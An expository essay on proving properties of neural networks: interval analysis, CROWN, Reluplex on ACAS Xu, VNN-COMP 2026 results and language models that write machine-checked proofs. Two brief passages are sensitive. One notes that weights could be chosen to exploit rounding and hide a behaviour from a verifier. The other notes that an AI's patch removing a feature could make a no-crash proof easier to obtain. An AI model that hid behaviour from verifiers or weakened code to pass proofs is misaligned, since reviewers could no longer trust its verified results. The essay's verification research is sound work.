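Finding a network that suits interval analysis is hard in general. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem from ReLU to most unit types in use, then studied the seemingly easier task of finding, to within δ, the smallest and largest outputs of a network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5, answering "0.5" for both is always close enough. For any smaller δ, the task is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical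 formula has a solution. They show this by turning a formula into a network whose largest output is above 0.5 + δ if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and at most 0.5 − δ if none does. An efficient way to rebuild any network in a form that suits interval analysis would therefore make it possible to solve all such formulas quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

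This result concerns the worst case. The hard networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, and a network trained on photographs may be easier. Even so, the known construction is infeasible for photographs because it relies on a grid over the whole input region. With ten steps per input, two inputs give 100 cells. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 3,072 inputs and would give 10³⁰⁷² cells.

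### Three points on a line

In practice, certified networks have remained well behind ordinary ones. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) reported that the best certified network on CIFAR-10 was provably right, even under small changes to the image, for 60.5% of pictures, while ordinary networks labelled more than 95% correctly. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) put the figures at less than 63% and more than 99%.

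Mirman and colleagues looked for an explanation in the limits of interval analysis, and they needed only three points. Let the desired output be negative at x = −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. The network

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

computes 1 minus the distance from 0, so it is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. That is as robust as a network for these points can be. But for inputs from −0.6 to 0.6, interval analysis lets both ReLU units reach 0.6 at the same time, which no single input can cause, and reports outputs as low as −0.2. The true minimum is 0.4. The method proves the output positive only for ranges that extend less than 0.5 to each side of 0.

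Other networks do better, but Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network of any size or shape allows interval analysis to succeed on every range that stops short of the boundary. The output is continuous and must change sign at −1 and 1, so it equals 0 at both. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network returns the same value at two points, interval analysis computes limits that include that value for some range strictly between them. This means the limits for some range strictly between −1 and 1 include 0, so the method cannot prove the output positive on that range.

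This doesn't contradict the theorem of Baader and colleagues, which the same three researchers had proved two years earlier. On a range such as −0.99 to 0.99, the target is at least 0.01, so choosing a δ below 0.01 yields a network that interval analysis can certify on that range. Such a network exists for every range that stops short of the boundary, but no single network works for all of them.

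Mirman and colleagues say that their theorem explains the gap in certified accuracy, but this is doubtful. Tests on images use changes of a small, fixed size. If images with different labels are always more than twice that far apart, some continuous function classifies all of them robustly, and the theorem of Baader and colleagues implies that some network does so provably. The three-point theorem of Mirman and colleagues concerns changes that go all the way to the boundary. Their result for networks with a single hidden layer is more relevant, because it requires a proof only for a fixed distance around each point. They place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels. If the distance is 0.5, interval analysis cannot certify any such network on nine points, regardless of how many units it has. A single hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function, but not always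 in a form that interval analysis can certify.

More precise methods also have limits. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) studied methods that go through a network layer by layer and enclose the possible values in a convex shape, one without dents or gaps. They proved that even the best such method can miss the true bounds by an arbitrarily large amount. Adding suitable units to the network or splitting the input region into pieces makes exact bounds possible again.

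### Real numbers and stored numbers

All these theorems assume exact arithmetic, and a computer rounds. Baader and colleagues' construction contains a small network that returns the smaller of two numbers:

½ (ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)).

Hwang and colleagues point out that rounding breaks it. If x = 1 and y = 0.0000000001, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both x + y and x − y to 1, so the network returns 0 instead of y. A theorem about real numbers therefore does not carry over to the network that actually runs, just as the proof about the three-line program did not for 32-bit integers.

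Hwang and colleagues proved a replacement that is stronger than the original. Their target can be any function, continuous or not, with each value rounded to the nearest number the machine can store. For inputs between −1 and 1, there is a network for which interval analysis, carried out in the same rounded arithmetic, returns exactly the smallest and largest values of the rounded target on every box. The theorem covers the common number formats and most practical units, including ReLU, as long as the software rounds each unit's output correctly.

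Exactness is possible because a machine can store only finitely many numbers between −1 and 1, so the network has to match a finite table, with about two billion entries for a single 32-bit input. The theorem holds even for networks whose activation function returns its input unchanged. In exact arithmetic, such a network could only compute a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, but rounding errors make it nonlinear, and the proof uses those errors to construct the functions it needs.

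The theorem implies that if a robust classifier exists, so does a network that makes the same predictions and that interval analysis can prove robust. However, building the network by this construction requires already having the classifier, and nobody has one for photographs. The theorem shows that neither networks nor interval analysis prevents provable robustness in principle, but engineers still have to find the right function from examples.

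### Properties that survive any training

A designer can also choose the family so that every member has the desired property. A layer's weights map one list of numbers to another. If this map never moves two points further apart in any layer, the whole network never increases distances, because ReLU doesn't either. This property is called 1-Lipschitz continuity. If such a network's output for some input is 0.4, no input within a distance of 0.4 can make the output negative. This holds whatever the data and however badly training goes, provided that the training program keeps every layer within the limit.

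*Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, 2026) proves that ReLU networks obeying this strict rule can come arbitrarily close to every 1-Lipschitz function on any closed, bounded region. They cannot represent the absolute value of x exactly, which is partly why researchers designed other units. A large language model helped with the construction and with a formal version of the proof, which Lean has checked. The networks may need to be extremely deep, and Goujon notes that the theorem does not cover how well they train. *Structure-Preserving Reconstruction of Convex Lipschitz Functionals on Hilbert Spaces from Finite Samples* (2026) describes another class, whose members are also convex for every admissible choice of weights.

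These guarantees cover only properties that someone could build in beforehand. No known rule about weights makes every member of a family recognise pedestrians.

### Bounds on an error rate

Hornik and colleagues also cite work on learning by White, who proved that a fitted network approaches the target as the number of examples grows, provided the number of units also grows at a suitable rate. This result describes a limit, so an engineer can't use it to judge how good today's network is.

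Learning theory offers bounds for a finite number of examples. The simplest one uses a test set. Suppose that an engineer draws n test examples independently from the same source as all future inputs, and that the network is wrong on a fraction e of them. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on future inputs is at most

e + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 0.015. If a network gets 1% of the test examples wrong, the bound therefore puts its true error rate at no more than about 2.5%. The bound fails for at most one in a hundred randomly drawn test sets.

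A bound based on the training examples is harder to obtain, because the network was trained to fit them. The crudest version replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ), where M is the number of networks that training could have produced. With a million weights of 32 bits each, M can be as large as 2 to the power of 32 million. With 50,000 examples, the second term is then about 15, and since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound rules nothing out. Theorists have found better bounds, but the calculation shows why this kind of guarantee is difficult to get for a rich family of networks.

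Even a tight bound limits only the network's average error on future inputs, assuming that they keep coming from the same source as the examples, and its probability refers to the draw of those examples. It doesn't prove that the network is right about any particular input. A network with an error rate below 2.5% could be wrong about every pedestrian at night, if such images make up less than 2.5% of what the camera records.

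## Proving properties of a trained network

A network verifier takes one trained network and a stated property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a region, including rare ones. Such a proof would rule out mistakes in that region that a bound on the error rate allows.

The small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) can illustrate the main methods. Suppose an engineer needs f(x) to be at most 0.6 for every x between 0 and 1.

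### A bound on two ReLU units

Interval analysis needs less computation than the other methods. For x between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second receives a value between −0.5 and 0.5, so it outputs one between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second range from the first puts f(x) between −0.5 and 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. The output could reach 1 only if x were 1 in the first unit and at most 0.5 in the second, but both units use the same x.

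We can prove the claim by splitting on the sign of x − 0.5 and writing each unit's output as a formula in x instead of a range. If x is at most 0.5, the second unit outputs 0 and f(x) = x, which is at most 0.5. If x is at least 0.5, the second unit outputs x − 0.5, so f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. In both cases f(x) is at most 0.5, so the claim holds for every x between 0 and 1. Splitting alone would not have been enough, because for x between 0.5 and 1, plain ranges still allow the first unit to output 1 while the second outputs 0.

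Another option is to keep using ranges but split the input into smaller pieces. On a piece from a to a + 0.1, where a is at least 0.5, interval analysis gives an upper bound of (a + 0.1) − (a − 0.5) = 0.6, which is just enough. Five such pieces, plus one for 0 to 0.5, complete the proof. This is practical for a network with one input, but a photograph would require far too many pieces, as does the grid in Baader and colleagues' construction.

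Most current verifiers therefore keep track of formulas. Interval analysis is the simplest kind of bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, ranges that are certain to contain a network's values. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a more precise kind called CROWN. If a ReLU unit's input z lies between l and u, and l is negative and u positive, the method encloses the unit between two straight lines:

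λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where λ is any number from 0 to 1.

It then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until the output has bounds that are linear in the original inputs. For f, the lower line gives f(x) ≤ x − λ(x − 0.5), which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5λ. With λ = 0 the bound is 1, no better than before, but with λ = 1 it is 0.5, which proves the claim without any splitting. A poor choice of λ makes the bound looser, but the bound still holds. A refinement called α-CROWN finds good values of λ by following the slope of the bound, much as training finds good weights.

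Bounding each ReLU with lines also works on a network where interval analysis failed. For 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x between −0.6 and 0.6, the upper bounds on the two ReLUs are the lines 0.5(x + 0.6) and 0.5(0.6 − x). These sum to 0.6 for every x, so the output is at least 0.4, which is the true minimum.

They fail in other cases, as the theorem of Mao and colleagues implies they must. Suppose the claim about f covers x from −1 to 1. The first unit can then be on or off too, and its upper line is 0.5(x + 1). The best choice of λ, 0.5, gives f(x) ≤ 0.75, which is too weak to prove the claim. Splitting on the sign of x solves this. If x is negative, both units output 0, and so does f. Otherwise, the earlier proof applies.

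Verifiers automate this as branch and bound. They compute bounds, and if the bounds don't settle the claim, they split the problem in two and compute new bounds for each part. They can split it by dividing the input region or by fixing one unit as on or off. They continue until they have proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. Branch and bound is complete, meaning that with enough time it always reaches an answer. A method that computes bounds only once is incomplete because it can return "unknown".

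### Searching for a counterexample

One can also start from the failure. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote the network and the opposite of the desired property as a single list of constraints and had a solver look for numbers that satisfy all of them. For f with x between 0 and 1, the list is

0 ≤ x ≤ 1, z = x − 0.5, a = ReLU(z), y = x − a, y ≥ 0.6.

A solution would be a counterexample, so the property holds if no solution exists. Every constraint except a = ReLU(z) is linear, and a standard algorithm, the simplex method, quickly decides whether linear constraints have a solution. The ReLU constraint means that either z ≥ 0 and a = z, or z ≤ 0 and a = 0. In one case y is 0.5 and in the other it is at most 0.5, so there is no solution. Programs that combine logical cases with arithmetic like this are called SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers.

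A solver that tried every combination of cases would have to check 2ⁿ combinations for n units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, avoids most of them. It temporarily allows violations of ReLU constraints, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

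No known method avoids the explosion in every instance, because a network can encode a logic puzzle, as in the proof by Wang and colleagues. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "A or B or not C" becomes the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network has one such unit for each clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum, so it equals 1 exactly when every clause is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 could also make this output 1 without solving the puzzle, so a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The claim "no input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

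So deciding whether a counterexample exists is at least as hard as solving such puzzles. The problem is also in the class NP, since only linear constraints remain once we know which units are on and which are off. It is therefore NP-complete, and a fast method for every ReLU network is as unlikely as a fast method for every such puzzle. Running the network once is enough to check a counterexample, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

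Verifiers can handle puzzles of moderate size in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 networks built this way from random puzzles with up to 100 variables. Half of the puzzles have solutions, and four verifiers got all 100 right.

### Collision avoidance in 2017

Reluplex became well known for its results on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified aircraft hardware, and were considering replacing it with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and takes five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear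 of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

Engineers had tested the original system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which still left gaps between the tested points. Earlier verification tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

- If the other aircraft is straight ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved two versions of this, each for 42 networks, in about eight hours and three and a half hours.
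- If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours, after some 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four.
- If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. For the one network tested, the proof took more than five hours.

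Another property failed on 35 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The attempted proof had exposed a mistake in the specification, in Maurer's sense.

ACAS Xu suited the method unusually well. It has few inputs, each with a physical meaning, so engineers could specify the behavior they wanted without referring to any example. A proof can then cover a whole class of encounters, including ones nobody has recorded.

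### The 2026 competition

The same ten properties now make up one of the easier problem sets in VNN-COMP, an annual contest that began in 2020. They produce 186 claims, because the organisers check four of the properties on all 45 networks. In July 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per claim, including those Reluplex had failed to settle. One of them, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds.

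The main part of the contest had 3,373 claims. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines the straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was close behind with 3,108 claims settled. Two researchers, Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe, had produced it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. The winner's results on some of the problem sets show how much depends on the kind of network:

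| Network | Parameters | Claims | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
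| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

(The percentages say little about networks in general, because the people who propose problems often leave out the easy ones.)

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, compared with 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it. But each claim concerns a single photograph and limited changes to its pixels, in some cases to just one pixel. When the input region is that small, many ReLU units stay on or stay off throughout it, and the verifier doesn't need to split those units into separate cases. An ACAS Xu claim about every encounter with a slow, distant aircraft covers far more of a network's behaviour. The VGG-16 result therefore doesn't show that verifiers can prove ACAS-style properties of large networks.

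Most claims about image classifiers are of this local kind, called robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every picture within a small distance of a given one. Such a proof does not show that the original picture's label is correct.

Training can make robustness easier to prove. For the 2026 contest, Konstantin Kaulen trained networks for this purpose and then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each. On CIFAR-10, the best network labelled 83.5% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and for 66.0% it was provably correct even if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255, up from 60.5% in 2021. For changes of up to 8 steps, the best certified figure was 35.5%, from a network that labelled only 57.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. In the 2-step test, a wider network did slightly better on unaltered pictures, but 14% of its checks reached the 1,000-second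 limit without an answer.

Memory also limits what can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard tools keep all of a network's weights and the coefficients of the bounding lines on a single graphics processor. Spreading only the weights over two processors gave exactly the same bounds and reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. Spreading the bound calculations as well halved peak memory, but their program then fell back on interval analysis for some middle layers, which moved the final bounds by more than 700 on one six-layer network. Once branch and bound starts, the separate slopes that α-CROWN stores for every unit take up more memory than the weights.

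### Transformers and text

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than ReLU networks. Their characteristic component, attention, multiplies pairs of intermediate values, uses exponentials to turn the products into weights, and mixes information from different parts of the input with those weights. Products and exponentials aren't made of straight pieces, so fixing a unit as on or off no longer leaves a linear problem.

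The vision transformers in the contest had only two or three layers. Their designers had shrunk them and replaced one standard component. The networks label about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Even when pixel values could change by only one step in 255, the winning verifier could not prove or disprove 77 of the 200 claims.

Text poses an additional problem because words don't vary continuously. One could require a property to hold for every text up to a certain length, but GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens.

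*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier treating the model as a black box would, in the worst case, have to try every text in the input set. Verifiers that look inside the model can avoid this, but the paper argues that they still need the set to have a compact description, such as a simple grammar.

The usual substitute is to let the numbers that represent each token vary slightly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this to the whole of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and tests whether the predicted next token can change. Within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 test inputs. These certificates are not proofs, because the method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor chosen by experiment. A factor of 1.5 certified 54%, but random sampling and deliberate attacks exposed false certificates, so the researchers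 raised the factor to 2 to eliminate them. Since each token has one fixed list of numbers, a region this small may also contain no text other than the original.

In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) splits a language model into its blocks, makes a copy of each, and measures how much the copy's output differs from the original's on a set of prompts. A theorem checked in Lean then combines these errors. If the copy of each block i is never wrong by more than εᵢ, and no block j multiplies the difference between two inputs by more than Lⱼ, the copied model differs from the original by at most the sum of the εᵢ, each multiplied by the factors Lⱼ of all later blocks. These factors can make the bound much larger than the individual errors. With twelve blocks, an error of 0.001 in each, and a factor of 2 per block, the bound is 0.001 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048), or about 4.1.

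The theorem requires each εᵢ to hold for every input, but the measurements cover only the chosen prompts, and one GPT-2 experiment used only two. Andric acknowledges this and calls the certificates empirical summaries. The copies in these experiments also reuse the original weights, so the tiny errors mostly show that two programs do the same arithmetic. Even a complete proof would show only that the copy resembles the model, not that the model behaves well.

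### False proofs

A verifier is itself a program, and its "proved" can be wrong. Rounding is one reason. Take the network

ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216, with x between 0 and 1.

Suppose a network takes an input x between 0 and 1, adds 16,777,216, and then subtracts 16,777,216. In exact arithmetic it returns x. The common 32-bit format rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216, so a verifier that computes its bounds in that format finds that the output is always 0. It then "proves" that the output never exceeds 0.5, which is false on a machine that uses 64-bit numbers, where the network returns 1 when x is 1. Conversely, a verifier that uses exact fractions can correctly prove that the output equals x, while 32-bit software in a vehicle returns 0 every time. Training is unlikely to produce such weights, but someone who wanted to hide a behaviour from a verifier could choose them.

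Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if it was above a millionth, but conceded that this "does not guarantee soundness". A verifier can guard against rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the example, this gives a range of 0 to 2, which is correct but wider than necessary. PyRAT offers such protection on ordinary processors.

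Translating the network is another weak point. Verifiers usually read networks in a format called ONNX, and Cordeiro and colleagues complain that it has no formal definition. Its documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, only as an operator that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". If the verifier and the running software interpret such an operation differently, the proof is about a different network from the one that runs.

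Verification tools can also have ordinary bugs. In the 2026 contest, the organisers penalised at least one answer from eight of the thirteen tools. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955 penalised answers, largely because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. Such errors do little harm, since anyone who runs the counterexample will see that it fails. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 penalised answers. The winner had one, in a set of problems with counterexamples planted where the usual searches are likely to miss them. Vibecheck had none, although an AI system wrote it.

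A false proof is harder to catch, because the organisers generally don't know the right answer. If two tools disagree, a valid counterexample refutes the proof, but if nobody finds one, the proof is counted as correct. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims, 77 more than the overall winner, and received full marks. Those proofs may all be correct, but the people who proposed the problems had removed the pictures with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. ACT also received ten penalties on other problems.

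Even a counterexample can be disputed when it lies close to the boundary. Contests before 2026 accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so the organisers could count both one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly. If its output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against another tool's proof.

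### Certificates in exact arithmetic

Verifiers could instead provide evidence that a much simpler program can check. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a design of this kind that uses Farkas certificates. A Farkas certificate proves that a list of linear inequalities has no solution. It consists of a non-negative multiplier for each inequality, chosen so that when each inequality is multiplied by its number and the results are added, the variables cancel and leave a contradiction.

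The proof about f has two cases. When the second unit is off, y equals x, and the constraints include x ≤ 0.5 and −x ≤ −0.6. With both multipliers equal to 1, these add up to 0 ≤ −0.1, which is false. When the unit is on, y equals 0.5, so the constraints include y ≤ 0.5 and −y ≤ −0.6, which add up to the same false inequality. A checker only needs to confirm that the multipliers aren't negative, the sums are right and the two cases cover every input. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, and its result doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers or whether the verifier has bugs.

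For a large network, the certificate is a tree with a contradiction at the end of every branch, and the checker must also confirm the bounding lines used in the proof. Gokavarapu proves that such a tree guarantees the property and outlines how to test the design on problems from the contest. The tree could be very large, since Reluplex needed 1.5 million splits for one ACAS Xu property. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the contest, so for now the contest's results depend on trusting the tools.

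An exact certificate removes the need to trust the verifier. We still have to trust that the network was translated correctly, and that what was proved with exact fractions also holds for the rounded numbers the running software uses.

### The case for continuing

Dougherty called proofs about learned components a "nonstarter", and Hatfield-Dodds considered the numbers inside a model intractable. For large language models, the evidence so far supports them. Nobody has proved anything about GPT-2 that a user would recognise as good behaviour, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Faster verifiers alone would not fix this, because there is also no specification of good behaviour for them to check. Anyone who takes this view will prefer to put a verified guard around the network rather than try to verify the network itself.

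Cordeiro and colleagues, who continue the work, argue that a network cannot reliably learn robustness from its training data alone, because robustness concerns inputs that are not in the data. Somebody therefore has to specify it and check it. They acknowledge that their field specifies properties poorly. Engineers want good behaviour on all the inputs a network will really meet, but usually no mathematical description of those inputs exists, so they specify behaviour only for small regions around the training examples. In the format that verifiers read, a one-line definition of robustness for a small image takes a couple of thousand lines. The 2026 contest introduced a new version of the format that can at least express claims comparing two networks or two runs of the same one.

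The case for proving properties of a trained network is strongest when the network is small and its inputs are measurements. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, because certification authorities will want evidence about such functions. The claims to be checked include some that an engineer can state without reference to any example, such as an expected range of lifetimes for given ranges of sensor readings. Verifiers proved 45 of the 62 claims and found counterexamples to the other 17, and both results help someone decide whether to install the network.

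The contract ψ in Daggitt and colleagues' steering example belongs to this group and has the same form as the claim that f(x) is at most 0.6. Once a verifier has proved ψ, the proof about the car needs no assumptions about how the network steers, though it still assumes that the position readings are accurate to within the stated noise.

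## Learned systems that find proofs for an independent checker

A neural network can also help with verification by searching for proofs. People used to write most proofs in Lean, Rocq and Isabelle by hand, but large language models now write many of them. These models don't need formal guarantees about their behavior for this job, because a proof checker examines every proof they produce.

### Guesses and error messages

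Suppose that addition of whole numbers has two axioms, n + 0 = n and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1, and that someone wants a proof that 0 + n = n for every n. A person first writes this statement in the checker's language. The model then proposes a proof, perhaps "this is the first axiom". The checker rejects it with an error message, because the statement has 0 + n where the axiom has n + 0. Given the message, the model proposes a proof by induction, which shows that the statement holds for 0 and that whenever it holds for n it also holds for n + 1. The first axiom gives 0 + 0 = 0. The second gives 0 + (n + 1) = (0 + n) + 1, which equals n + 1 if 0 + n = n. The checker accepts this proof, which ends the search.

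*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) calls writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and force the model to retry. This argument requires a sound checker, which accepts a proof only if the statement is true wherever its premises hold. Soundness applies to any submitted text, including random letters and text written to deceive, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Once the checker has accepted a proof, the model is no longer needed.

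A poor model wastes time and money and may never find a proof. If it fails, the statement may be false, or true but too hard for the model to prove. But the model can't get a false statement accepted as a theorem, as long as the checker is sound and the statement stays the same.

In principle, a program could eventually find any proof that exists without a model, by trying every possible text in order of length. But a proof with 100 steps and 1,000 options at each step is one candidate among 10³⁰⁰. Training a model helps because it makes good guesses more likely. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, proved about 45% of a set of olympiad algebra problems with two minutes of chip time for each. With 12 hours it proved 53%, and with 50 days, which included extra training on each problem, it proved 68%. In combinatorics,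 the same increase in time raised the figure only from 11% to 18%.

A checker also makes much longer proofs possible, because the model can submit each part separately. Suppose a proof needs 100 intermediate results, called lemmas, and the model gets each one right nine times out of ten. If the model wrote the whole proof in one go, it would succeed about once in 38,000 tries. If the checker examines each lemma as soon as the model writes it, the model repeats only the failures and needs about 111 lemma attempts on average.

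Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a very large proof of this kind. Its model Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's original proof is 129 pages long and took months to check.

### Signal and 26,000 trusted lines

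Proving a program correct, unlike solving an olympiad question, requires somebody to first define what the program should do. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, which proves properties of software, and reported its results on Signal, the messaging app whose encryption WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. According to *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (Ganglani, 2026), researchers used several models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed each one. Agents, meaning models that work through long tasks using software tools, then wrote the proofs for Lean to check.

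The theorems concern a compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the program is a small command-line tool for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones. It uses Signal's library, libsignal, to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. The work took four weeks, and the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, though DeepMind's own Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, put the figure at over three million. Nobody has to trust the proof, but people do have to trust about 26,000 other lines, which define the security properties and describe what the processor's instructions do.

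The proofs address four properties against attackers with ordinary computers. Outsiders cannot read the messages (confidentiality) or forge them (authenticity). Someone who steals a phone's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages (forward secrecy), and the conversation becomes secure again once the phones agree on fresh keys (post-compromise security). These results are computational, meaning that they limit an attacker's chance of success within a given amount of computing, and they assume that the underlying ciphers are hard to break. For example, an attacker who tries 2⁴⁰ keys against a cipher with 2¹²⁸ possible keys has a 2⁻⁸⁸ chance of finding the right one, if no method beats guessing.

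The agents used a symbolic model to prove that the handshake that starts a conversation stays secret from an attacker with a future quantum computer. A symbolic model treats cryptography as perfect, so the only way to read an encrypted message is with its key. A proof in this model can rule out mistakes in how a protocol uses its ciphers, such as sending a key unencrypted, but it cannot reveal that a cipher is weak. The evidence of secrecy is therefore weaker for the quantum attacker than for the less powerful one.

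There are more than twice as many trusted lines as lines of verified C code in seL4, and Lean cannot check whether they describe what people want. DeepMind's team tested them by restoring two old bugs in copies of the program. In both cases the system produced a checked proof that the altered program violates one of the symbolic security theorems. This is an advantage over the specification of the Lean compression library, which a useless compressor could satisfy. But two known bugs are a small sample, and the violations EconoTimes reports involve only the symbolic theorems.

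The agents also flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review. The proofs leave out key generation and other parts of libsignal. Ganglani adds that they don't cover crashes, memory leaks or the Signal app itself. If the app generated predictable keys, an attacker could read every message even though all the theorems still held.

### Every input below 64 MB

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, chose a requirement that takes much less work to write down. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, running them on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Small test programs, called entry points, pass each input to the library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the two companies turned such tests into proofs.

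EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved a no-crash theorem for each of 239 entry points in 123 libraries. Each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A test shows this for only one input, and the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs rely on models of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, which are both part of the trusted base.

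Smith (2026) reports a total of 180 million lines of proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Writing so much by hand would be impractical for any team. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years.

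The search for a proof also exposes bugs that fuzzing misses. If a program crashes only when a file starts with four particular bytes, random inputs will trigger the crash about once in 4 billion runs, though real fuzzers choose their inputs more cleverly. Someone trying to prove that the program never crashes has to consider that case and will be unable to complete the proof. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A program with this kind of bug writes data past the end of the space it has set aside, which attackers can sometimes exploit to take control of it.

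These theorems rule out a dangerous class of failure, but they don't require a library to do its job. A library that ignored its input and exited would satisfy them. Claude patched some of the code before proving it safe, and a patch that removed a feature could make the proof easier. Ordinary tests and human reviewers have to catch such patches. Claude proved a stronger property of the zlib code in the Linux kernel, that it follows the published standard for its data format. The proofs are also limited to code compiled for RISC-V. Most servers and phones have other processors, and a library compiled for one of those is a different program that needs its own proof.

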